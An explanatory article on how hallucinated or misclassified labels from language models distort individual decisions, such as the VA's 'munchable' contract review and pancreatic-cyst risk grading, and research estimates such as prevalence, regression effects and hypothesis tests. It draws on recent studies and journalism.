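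Reinforcement learning can build the penalty into training. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 sets a threshold of 50% and λ = 3 a threshold of 75%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty produces a single threshold. That is a problem if the same model sorts product reviews and patient records, which may need different thresholds. Its proposed method lets the user set the threshold, and it largely preserved the models' general abilities.

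*CalibraRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions from supplied documents, a task closer to classification than answering trivia questions is. The training discourages both wrong answers and needless abstention, and it measures the model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. For a one-word label, that average would cover only a token or two.

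Abstention training can also make a model decline cases that it should have answered. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to write "I don't know" and was then tested on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, of which 44.7% had no answer. The model also declined questions that had an answer but were too hard for it. This counts as a mistake on the benchmark, though declining is better than a wrong answer. If a model in a pipeline declines because the document lacks the evidence, somebody has to find another document, but if it declines because the case is too hard for it, a person can label the case from the same text. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish these two reasons.

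The SimpleQA figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. GPT-5-mini gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions when it was not instructed to guess. This trade-off was favorable only because its guesses on those questions were so poor. Kalai and colleagues also had each of the four larger models answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 71% to 61% and its wrong ones from about 28% to 9%, so it lost roughly one correct answer for every two errors avoided. Many classification tasks are easier than SimpleQA. If a model withholds labels from cases where it would have been right 80% of the time, it loses four correct labels for each error it avoids. Abstaining then helps only if a wrong label does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

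## How an invented detail becomes a wrong decision about one case

When a pipeline extracts values from a document before labelling it, it passes them to a fixed rule or a second prompt. A false value makes the final label wrong only if that later step uses it and the error moves the case across a boundary between labels.

Pancreatic cysts are common, and a small percentage turn into cancer. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction*, Rasromani, Kang and colleagues (2025) had language models extract the features of these cysts from the written reports of CT and MRI scans. A fixed rule then gave each patient a risk category, and growth of 2.5 mm a year or more was enough to move a patient out of the low-risk category.

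In one report, a model calculated the time between two scans as 222 days, or seven months, when it was 192 days, or six months. If the cyst had grown by 3 mm, the mistake would lower the calculated growth rate from 6 to 5.1 mm a year, and the risk category would stay the same. If it had grown by 1.4 mm, the rate would fall from 2.8 to 2.4 mm a year, and a patient with no other warning signs would wrongly count as low risk.

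### From wrong fields to wrong labels

Suppose a model extracts ten fields from each document, gets each one right 97% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The share of cases with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

Far fewer than 26% of the final labels need be wrong. Some fields play no part in the rule, as with the location of a cyst. Many errors are too small to cross a boundary. Another field may also settle the label already: a cyst with a thickened wall is outside the low-risk category however slowly it grows. If one error in ten is enough to change the label, each field produces a wrong label in 0.3% of cases, and the share of wrong labels is about

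$$1 - (1 - 0.03 \times 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.03$$

(This leaves out errors that matter only in combination.)

The figure of one in ten is an assumption, and some rules are much more sensitive to errors. For example, a screening rule that flags a case if any of ten yes/no fields is "yes" turns field errors into false alarms far more often than into missed cases. When all ten answers are truly "no", a single error raises a false alarm, so the rule wrongly flags 26% of these cases. If three answers are truly "yes", the case can go unflagged only if the model misses all three, which happens about 27 times in a million.

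Errors also tend to cluster, because missing pages in a document can make several fields wrong at once. At the extreme, a model gets all ten fields wrong in the same 3% of cases. Only 3% of cases then contain an error, but the labels for those cases are based entirely on wrong information.

When a second prompt makes the decision instead of a rule, nobody can work out in advance whether an invented detail will change the result. A rule uses only the fields it mentions, but any detail in a prompt may influence the model's label, and the boundary between the labels isn't written down anywhere.

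### The veterans' contracts

The AI contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a second prompt. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March and wrote a tool for the VA's review the next day, using AI to help with the code. The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if the department could supposedly do without them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the flagged contracts and published its investigation that June.

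The script put each contract through an OpenAI model twice. On the first pass, the model extracted the contract number, the total value and other details. On the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable" and gave a reason. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or a few pages. Experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

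The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field but still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients, at VA medical centres that included three sites in Maryland. Its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model had extracted none of this, and it treated the lack of evidence that the contract helped patients as a reason to cancel it. A line of code that sent every contract with no extracted details to a person would have prevented this label.

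### Fabrication, misreading and bad instructions

ProPublica describes the contract values as hallucinated, but the causes it found are more ordinary. Sometimes the script had given the model an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount in it, which the model may have read correctly. In other cases the model reported an irrelevant number from the page as the contract's value. The working definition counts the second kind of error as a hallucination because the document doesn't support the value, even though the model misread a number rather than making one up.

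It is less clear why so many contracts received exactly the same value. The model may have copied a number that appeared in many of the documents, such as a standard threshold printed on a form, or it may have repeatedly produced a number that was not in them. Either way, there was no need to extract contract values from the documents, because the public database USASpending already held accurate contract information.

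The false values probably changed few of the labels, although they are the best-known mistake in the case. The second prompt included a question about reasonable prices, but nearly every justification that ProPublica reviewed mentioned some form of "direct patient care", and a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work themselves. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its label, but if price had decided many cases, it would probably appear in more of the explanations. A false value of $34 million distorts a total of expected savings far more than it affects a yes-or-no label.

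The criteria probably did more harm. The prompt exempted "direct patient care" but didn't define "core medical/benefits" or what made a consultant necessary. It also required the model to distinguish between two types of service without specifying which type to keep. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that connectivity was several layers removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it in-house. The first reason is true. The model applied a bad criterion fairly sensibly, and a model that never invented anything might well give the same answer.

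The instructions also conflicted. According to Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprints the start of the prompt, the model was to spare healthcare IT infrastructure that directly supported patient care. It is unclear whether a hospital's internet connection qualifies. In another case, the model described a service as essential for accurate medical records and billing, but labelled it munchable because it was administrative.

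Other criteria required information that the model didn't have. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that deciding which jobs the VA could do itself takes a detailed understanding of medical care, management and available staff. The prompt listed tasks that the VA could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts as work the VA could do itself. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might do some of these jobs better, and that the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

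Revisions to the prompt seem to have made the problem worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that one passage in the prompt probably came from a session in which a colleague found the results not aggressive enough. If developers correct only for missed contracts, the model flags more contracts overall, including more that it should have left alone.

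Cutting off the documents also caused errors. The prompt told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, but it flagged very few for that reason, and procurement experts said the first few pages were unlikely to contain such information. A better definition of DEI or a more truthful model would not have helped with the text that the script never sent.

### What became of the list

Lavingia agreed that the tool had made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he would never recommend that anyone run the code and simply follow its output. He also said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong contract values and that no contract ended without human review. He described the output as a list for VA employees with the "munchable" contracts at the top.

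The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". He later told ProPublica that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the experts responsible for each contract, and that the terminations would not harm veterans' care. But the conditions for such reviews were poor. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

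ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for analyzing blood samples. This doesn't prove that the labels caused the cancellations, because people may have chosen the same contracts for their own reasons.

In June 2025 senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations, including the role of AI (Government Executive, 2025). *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports the main finding of the inspector general's September 2026 review, which was that the VA had terminated 435 of 2,210 contract actions and that those 435 were worth about $1.1 billion. The department had initially reported $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1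 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). These totals cover terminations across the department, whether or not the tool had flagged the contract.

Several of the errors the review found did not involve a language model. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) describes one entry sent to Congress that was about 284 times too high. The inspector general attributed the inflated values to a tracking dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who didn't know contracting terms. In July 2025 the VA told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts, but the correct number was 366. Most of the others were supply orders, including some for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps, that had ended normally. Somebody had applied too loose a definition of "terminated", much as the model had done with "munchable".

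The haste also began before the tool existed. On 21 February 2025, almost four weeks before Lavingia wrote it, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under 11 hours. When some offices didn't finish, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a later review found staff had generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, though they could have complied and still ended the wrong ones.

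### A pipeline that made few errors

The pancreatic-cyst pipeline also extracted fields before assigning a label, but its results were much better. Rasromani and colleagues tested it on 285 reports from the hospital system NYU Langone Health. A radiology resident and a medical student, supervised by a radiologist, supplied the reference labels. Each model filled in 20 fields, such as the size of the most worrying cyst and the diameter of the main pancreatic duct.

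The researchers compared GPT-4o with two small open models of eight billion parameters each, which they tested before and after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's output for about 6,000 other reports. In some versions, the model first had to quote the relevant passage for each field and reason from it to a value.

| Model | Quotes and reasons first | Fields correct | Risk category, macro-F1 | Precision, highest-risk group |
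|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 97% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek 8B, fine-tuned | Yes | 98% | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Yes | 97% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | No | 97% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek 8B, original | No | 79% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B, original | No | 80% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

With 20 fields at 97% accuracy and independent errors, 46% of reports would contain at least one error. The risk categories were wrong much less often, partly because fewer than half of the fields affect the category. When GPT-4o did not quote the report first, it got the time between scans right in only 68% of reports, yet its F1 for the risk category was still 0.94. That time affects the category only when the report describes growth, and usually only if the growth rate is close to 2.5 mm a year.

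All three fine-tuned versions had lower precision in the highest-risk group (0.83) than for low-risk cysts (0.97 to 0.99), though they still found 96% of the highest-risk cases. A patient belongs in the highest-risk group if the cyst contains an enhancing solid component or the main duct is at least 10 mm wide. Rasromani and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models cautious. A simpler explanation is that one false "yes" is enough to put a patient in this group, and the group is so small that a few false alarms lower its precision considerably. The test set had only 23 highest-risk cases. A precision of 0.83 corresponds to about five false alarms, compared with about two for GPT-4o with quotations, and that difference could easily be chance.

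High accuracy on a rare feature is also weak evidence that a model groups patients correctly. The original Llama model was right about enhancing nodules in 96% of reports. These nodules are one of the features that put a patient in the top group, yet the model's precision in that group was only 0.62.

### What the researchers counted as a hallucination

The researchers found no hallucinations in the versions that quoted first. They compared each quotation with the report, and at least 94.5% matched exactly. The rest had small changes that kept the meaning, such as corrected grammar or omitted words. The true hallucination rate could be zero or just low. If it were one in every 100 reports, there would still be none in a test of 285 about 6% of the time.

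The models made other mistakes even when they quoted the report accurately. GPT-4o marked one cyst as having thickened internal walls because the report's conclusion mentioned "progressive septal enhancement", although an earlier passage described the walls as thin. The quotation was real, so this is a misclassification. The most common errors were picking the wrong cyst, miscounting cysts and misapplying clinical logic.

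Three radiologists also reviewed 100 of the cases. At least one disagreed with the models in eight, and in seven of those the radiologists also disagreed with each other. In two cases they differed over growth close to the 2.5 mm limit, because some counted the exact days between scans and others rounded to whole months. In the one case where all three radiologists disagreed with both models, the models were wrong about the patient because they followed the report's text, which stated "There is enhancing mural nodules or solid components", probably with the word "no" missing. The agreement figures may be somewhat too high, since the radiologists could see the models' answers before giving their own.

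### Why the results differ

The two pipelines differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the gap. The cyst models received the whole report. Their prompt listed the phrases that counted as evidence for each feature. For example, "peripheral enhancement" counted as evidence of a thickened wall. The prompt also included instructions to leave missing values empty and not to make assumptions. The models extracted the values, and a rule based on published medical guidelines used them to determine who was at high risk.

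The table suggests that quoting before answering is only a modest safeguard. GPT-4o did slightly better with quotations, but that version also received a worked example, which may account for some of the gain. The fine-tuned Llama model did equally well without quotations. The clearest benefit of quotations was that researchers could trace an error to a passage.

Definitions and a fixed rule weren't enough either. Before fine-tuning, the small models got about a fifth of the fields wrong, even though they received the same definitions and the same rule processed their output. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. The task was also much easier than the VA's. Radiologists write reports to record exactly these features, but the opening pages of a contract don't show whether a hospital could manage without the contract.

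The cyst prompt has a default that resembles the ceiling-lift error. If a report doesn't mention a nodule, the model must answer "false", which points towards low risk. This is reasonable because radiologists normally mention a dangerous feature when they see one, so the omission is evidence that the feature is absent. In the contracts case, missing information was evidence only that the script had sent too little text or that the extraction had failed.

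### False details planted in a prompt

Once a false value reaches a second prompt, the next model might detect the error. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the descriptions. The researchers ran six models under three conditions, collected 5,400 answers, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

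Without a warning, the models hallucinated in response to the planted detail in roughly 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average across all six models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate, at 53% under standard settings, and the prompt lowered it to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely wording, did not significantly improve the rates. This is unsurprising because the planted detail came from the prompt, not from random variation in the answer. GPT-4o has since been replaced, so these rates may not apply to current models.

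A model that repeats an invented detail from its input is still faithful to that input, as is a classifier that correctly labels a faulty summary. If an earlier step in the pipeline invented the detail, only a comparison with the original record can reveal the error.

In a February 2026 follow-up by the same group, the models tended to accept statements written in confident clinical language without checking whether they were medically accurate, which may explain the earlier result (HLTH, 2026). Text generated by another model usually has that tone. According to the report, tools that summarise records could amplify errors from earlier AI output instead of catching them.

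These rates don't measure how often a wrong decision would follow. Omar and colleagues measured whether a model elaborated on a false detail, but a model could discuss a non-existent blood test at length and still recommend the right treatment. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) raise a similar objection to hallucination rates in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They tested five models on orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and sorted the unsupported answers by severity. An invented citation and an invented treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate, though they would lead a clinician to act very differently.

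### True details that should not matter

A true detail can also distort a label. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go to hospital. They created 50 synthetic patients with 15 relevant features each, such as current diagnosis and hours of sleep. Then, five at a time, they added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant features, such as eye colour, favourite sport and coffee drinking.

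Four models scored every version under four differently worded prompts, five times each, for a total of 44,000 runs. The measure of instability was the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the extra details, $\bar r_t$, and the average score without them, $\bar r_0$:

$$\Delta_t = |\bar r_t - \bar r_0|$$

The abstract reports significant effects across all models and prompts, but the detailed results are more mixed. After correction for multiple tests, instability rose significantly with the number of added details under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, scores changed most with the prompt for formal causal logic and least with the prompt for a clinician's judgement.

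The models also attached numbers and medical-sounding reasons to the irrelevant details. One answer added 0.5 to a patient's risk for having a driving licence, as a "potential barrier to accessing care". Another subtracted 0.1 for picking up litter, as a sign of healthy choices. The size and direction of these adjustments varied from patient to patient. Some prompts encouraged this by requiring the individual contributions to add up to the total. Panda and colleagues caution that the stated weights may not reflect what influenced the score.

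The claim that the first five details do the most damage is doubtful. Two averages of five runs will differ by chance even if the added details have no effect, and an absolute difference can't be negative, so measured instability jumps from zero as soon as there is a second set of runs to compare. A second set of runs without added details would have shown how much of the jump was noise. The further rise as details accumulated is better evidence that they affect the output. But the details listed as irrelevant include exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably consider, so some of the change in output may have been justified.

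A fixed rule would have given every version of a patient the same score, because it would have had no condition for coffee or litter. A developer who has to use a second prompt can get part of this protection by passing it only the fields that the decision needs. The study set no score above which a patient would be admitted, so it is unknown how many wrong decisions this would prevent. A small shift in score would matter only for patients close to such a cut-off.

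## How wrong labels distort counts, comparisons and estimated effects

When labels are used to estimate something about a whole population, errors in opposite directions usually don't cancel out, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Counts

The example classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 6.8% of cases positive, more than three times the true 2%. In general, the share of cases labelled positive, $\hat\pi$, is

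$$\hat\pi = Se\cdot\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi) = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi$$

The reported prevalence cannot fall below 1 − *Sp*, so this classifier reports 5% even if no case is positive. The factor *Se* + *Sp* − 1, here 0.9, shrinks every change in the true prevalence. If the true prevalence doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported prevalence rises from 6.8% to 8.6%, an increase of about a quarter.

Labelling a million cases would still give 6.8%, with a smaller margin of error around the wrong number. For a rare category, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on specificity. This classifier would need a specificity of 99.7% to report 2.2% instead of 6.8%. For a very common category, the classifier underestimates prevalence, reporting a true 90% as 86%.

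### Errors that cancel by accident

A count is exactly right when false alarms and missed cases are equally numerous. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found an example in an audit of three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, each with seven billion parameters. The models labelled tweets for six tasks under four different prompts. On hate speech, with the plainest prompt, they made these errors:

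| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Reported share of hate speech (true share 43.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Anyone who checked only the total would have thought Zephyr an excellent classifier, although it missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets. The match between the estimated and true totals also depends on how common hate speech is. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 26% of posts as hate speech on a forum where the true share is 5%. For two forums with true shares of 20% and 60%, the estimates would be 33% and 51%, so the measured difference would be 18 points instead of 40.

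The models also erred in opposite directions. On a separate task about offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. If a hate-speech monitoring project switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech would rise from 43% to 75%, even if what people wrote hadn't changed.

All three models undercounted tweets opposed to abortion under every prompt. Human annotators marked 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed, while the models marked between 25% and 54%, depending on the model and the prompt. They mostly labelled the tweets they missed "none". Telling the models that they were committed to safety lowered Mistral's figure from 44% to 37% but slightly raised Qwen's. Asking for brief reasoning first raised Mistral's to 54% but lowered Qwen's.

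Kotte suspects that post-training makes one model underuse a harsh label and another overuse it, but the three models differ in too many ways to test this. Mistral may instead have applied a broader definition of "hate speech", which the prompts didn't define. "None" is the cautious label for a tweet with little evidence in it, so part of the shift may come from models using it where human annotators inferred a stance. The abortion result also comes from only one topic and one platform.

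### When errors shrink a difference

Researchers often want to know how a label varies with something else, such as a drug or a political party. They put the labels into a regression, which estimates how an outcome differs with one or more explanatory variables. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the condition under which this works when the labels are the outcome. If *Y* is the true label, *Ŷ* the model's label and *X* the explanatory variables, then the errors *e* = *Ŷ* − *Y* must average zero at every value of *X*:

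$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid X] = 0$$

A simple comparison between groups can be correct even if the share measured in each group is wrong, as long as the average error is the same in every group. All the shares then move by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

Random errors in a measurement like weight can satisfy the condition, because some readings are too high and others too low. Random errors in a yes/no label generally can't. A true "yes" can only turn into a "no", and a true "no" only into a "yes", so the group with more true positives loses more of them and gains fewer false ones. If the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with true shares $p_1$ and $p_0$, the reported difference is

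$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

An annotator who flips 15% of labels at random reports 70% of the true difference. If there is no true difference, random errors don't create one on average. Systematic errors can create, hide or reverse a difference. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also distinguishes random error, which mainly weakens associations and makes estimates less precise, from systematic error, which biases estimates in a particular direction.

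Yang and Wang simulated both kinds. They created 10,000 fictional patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic, and three annotators who read the patients' records for a side effect. The drug multiplied the odds of the side effect by about 2.7, a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression. The first annotator flipped 15% of labels at random. The other two made no false alarms but missed true cases unevenly. One missed 25% of them among treated patients and 1% among the rest, and the other missed 3% and 30%, respectively. The percentages of patients in the table follow from these settings.

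| Labels | Accuracy | Treated patients with side effect | Other patients with side effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses cases mostly among treated patients | about 94% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses cases mostly among other patients | about 94% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth in this set-up. One of the two more accurate annotators would make the drug look much safer than it is, and the other would make it look more dangerous. Their accuracy was almost the same, so nobody could have predicted this difference from it.

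*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount. This is too strong for a difference between two groups' shares. If the groups are equally large and 5% of all labels are wrong, the difference can be off by at most 10 percentage points. But many published effects are smaller than that, and the limit rises to 50 points if one group contains only a tenth of the cases.

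### Two published studies with new labels

The simulation shows how uneven errors would affect results, but it doesn't test whether real models make them. Yang and Wang also had eight language models relabel the texts used in two published studies, then repeated the original analyses.

The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had graded the pupils' argumentative essays, and by their grades the programme had an effect of 0.44 for essays on social studies. With the models' grades the effect was always positive and statistically significant, but it ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). A school district would still learn that the programme works, but it would get very different answers about whether the programme is worth the money.

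Agreement with the human graders did not show which model to trust. Grades from gpt-oss-120B correlated most strongly with the human grades (0.73) but produced a modest effect, while those from Gemma-3-27B correlated less strongly (0.65) but came closest to the original result. The human graders may also have been wrong. All eight models found a smaller effect than the humans did, and the reanalysis has no third standard for checking which was right.

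The second study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. In the original, people recruited online judged whether each item attributed the news to Russian officials, and officials were mentioned more with good news than with bad (a difference of about 0.24). Two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, produced the opposite result, with officials more likely to be blamed for bad news. Others, including gpt-oss-120B, reproduced the original result.

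Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the news items, about as often as two coin tosses would. Some pairs of annotators disagreed on as many as 66%. Random mistakes would not produce that much disagreement if the models had applied the same definition. They probably used different definitions of attributing news to an official, and the original coders may not have settled on one either. Gemma-3-27B had come closest of the eight to the human result in the literacy trial, so a good result on one task did not make it a safe choice for another.

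### How often the conclusion changes

Two reanalyses are too few to show how common the problem is. The largest attempt to measure its frequency, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts per task.

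The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones? They ran each test once with the human labels and again with every set of model labels. A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Four things could go wrong:

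- The model's labels show a significant difference where the human labels do not (Type I error, a false positive).
- They miss a difference that the human labels show (Type II error).
- They show a significant difference in the opposite direction (Type S, for sign).
- They show a difference in the right direction but of the wrong size (Type M, for magnitude).

The overall risk is the average of the false positive rate when the human labels show no difference and the rate of missed or reversed differences when they show one.

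| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest model's labels were barely better than random ones. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but GPT-4o produced as many false positives as a model with one billion parameters. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% on average.

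The 31% is not the share of published findings that are wrong. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference, and the mix in a real field may be quite different. It also averages over tasks with very different risks, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran a further regression to find what makes a wrong conclusion likely. The strongest predictor was whether the analysis had found a significant difference, which accounted for 57% of the explained variation. The task accounted for 21%, distance from the 5% significance threshold for 10%, and label quality, measured by F1, for 8%. When the result with human labels was close to the threshold, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Agreement between human annotators had no clear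 relation to the risk, so a task that people find easy isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

Together, these factors explained only 15% of the variation in whether conclusions were right or wrong. Accurate labels helped on average, but on one task, some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The prompt accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation. Baumann and colleagues measured only whether prompts with worked examples did better than prompts without them, and detailed prompts better than brief ones, after allowing for the quality of the labels. Any benefit from better labels is counted under F1. Rewording a prompt can still change a result a great deal, even if no style of prompt is reliably safer, as their own findings on deliberate manipulation show. Camuffo and colleagues found that small design choices, such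 as the wording of a prompt or the choice of model, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points, and Kotte found that Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion varied by 17 points with the prompt.

### Choosing the result one wants

The rates above are for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a researcher could get a particular wrong answer by trying every combination of model and prompt and reporting only one. When there was no true difference, at least one combination gave a significant result in 94% of cases. When there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the figure for false positives to about 70% and the figure for hidden differences to about 68%.

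These percentages are weaker evidence about the quality of the labels than they seem. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 attempts. Ninety independent tests with a false-positive rate of only 5% would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, though the attempts here are not independent because they all use the same texts. A researcher who wanted 90 sets of human labels would have to pay for them and explain why. With a language model, the same researcher can now generate 90 sets privately in an afternoon, and the published paper will describe one plausible prompt.

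Baumann and colleagues call both problems "LLM hacking", after *p*-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one is significant, though the name suits the deliberate kind better. Many researchers probably do something in between, adjusting a prompt until the labels look sensible when labels that support the hypothesis are more likely to look sensible. Researchers who fix the model and prompt in advance can't select results in this way, but they still risk accidental errors.

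### When the label defines the groups

So far the label has been the outcome. Researchers also use labels to form the groups that they compare, for example when they infer people's race from their names and then compare voting behaviour. Each labelled group then contains people who belong in the other one, and this pulls the two averages together. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by

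$$\text{precision} + \text{NPV} - 1$$

where NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of cases labelled negative that are truly negative. For the example classifier with 2% prevalence this is 0.279 + 0.999 − 1, or about 0.28. If truly positive patients stay in hospital ten days longer than the others, the labelled groups will differ by less than three days. The same classifier shrinks a difference in its own labels by only 10%, so a model that is good enough for measuring an outcome may be useless for forming groups.

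Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured how wrong labels distort a comparison between groups, using 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B) and several older tools inferred each voter's race from their name, sometimes with an address. The true gap between White and Black voters in registration as Democrats was 53 percentage points. When the researchers used the inferred labels instead of self-reported race, they got a gap 36% to 65% smaller than the true one, depending on the tool.

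Missing labels caused a separate error. Claude Haiku gave a usable label for only half of the voters and labeled 89% of those correctly. It answered "Unknown" especially often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labeled were younger on average than Black voters overall. The true difference in average age between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Filling the gaps with labels from a tool that covers everyone removed the error due to missing labels, but not the error due to wrong ones.

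### How much of this is hallucination

Most of these studies count any disagreement with the human label as an error and don't record whether the text supported the model's answer. Many of the errors are surely misclassifications of texts that contain enough evidence for the correct label, so it would be wrong to say that hallucination changes 31% of conclusions.

Baumann and colleagues probably saw fewer unsupported labels than a typical project would, because they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Those texts often contain the least evidence for a label, and a researcher who labels a whole archive has to include them.

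An unsupported label may also distort results more than another wrong label would. When a text lacks the evidence for a label, the model has to rely on general associations, such as those between surnames and ethnic groups or between parties and tones of voice. When these associations involve the variables a researcher wants to compare, as they often do, the errors are systematic. The names study fits this explanation, since a name alone often can't establish a person's race. The study can't confirm the explanation, though, because the older tools also guess from names and produced the same kind of errors.

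### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in Baumann and colleagues' study are now out of date. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) ran the closest test on current models. They used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma 4, Llama and Mistral, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and repeated one regression on each of three datasets.

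According to human labels, Republican members of the US Congress posted uncivil tweets less often than Democrats, which gave a negative coefficient for Republicans. Labels from all ten combinations of language model and prompt gave a positive coefficient, and eight of the ten were statistically significant. RoBERTa, an older type of classifier that the researchers had trained on human labels for the same collection of tweets, came close to the human result.

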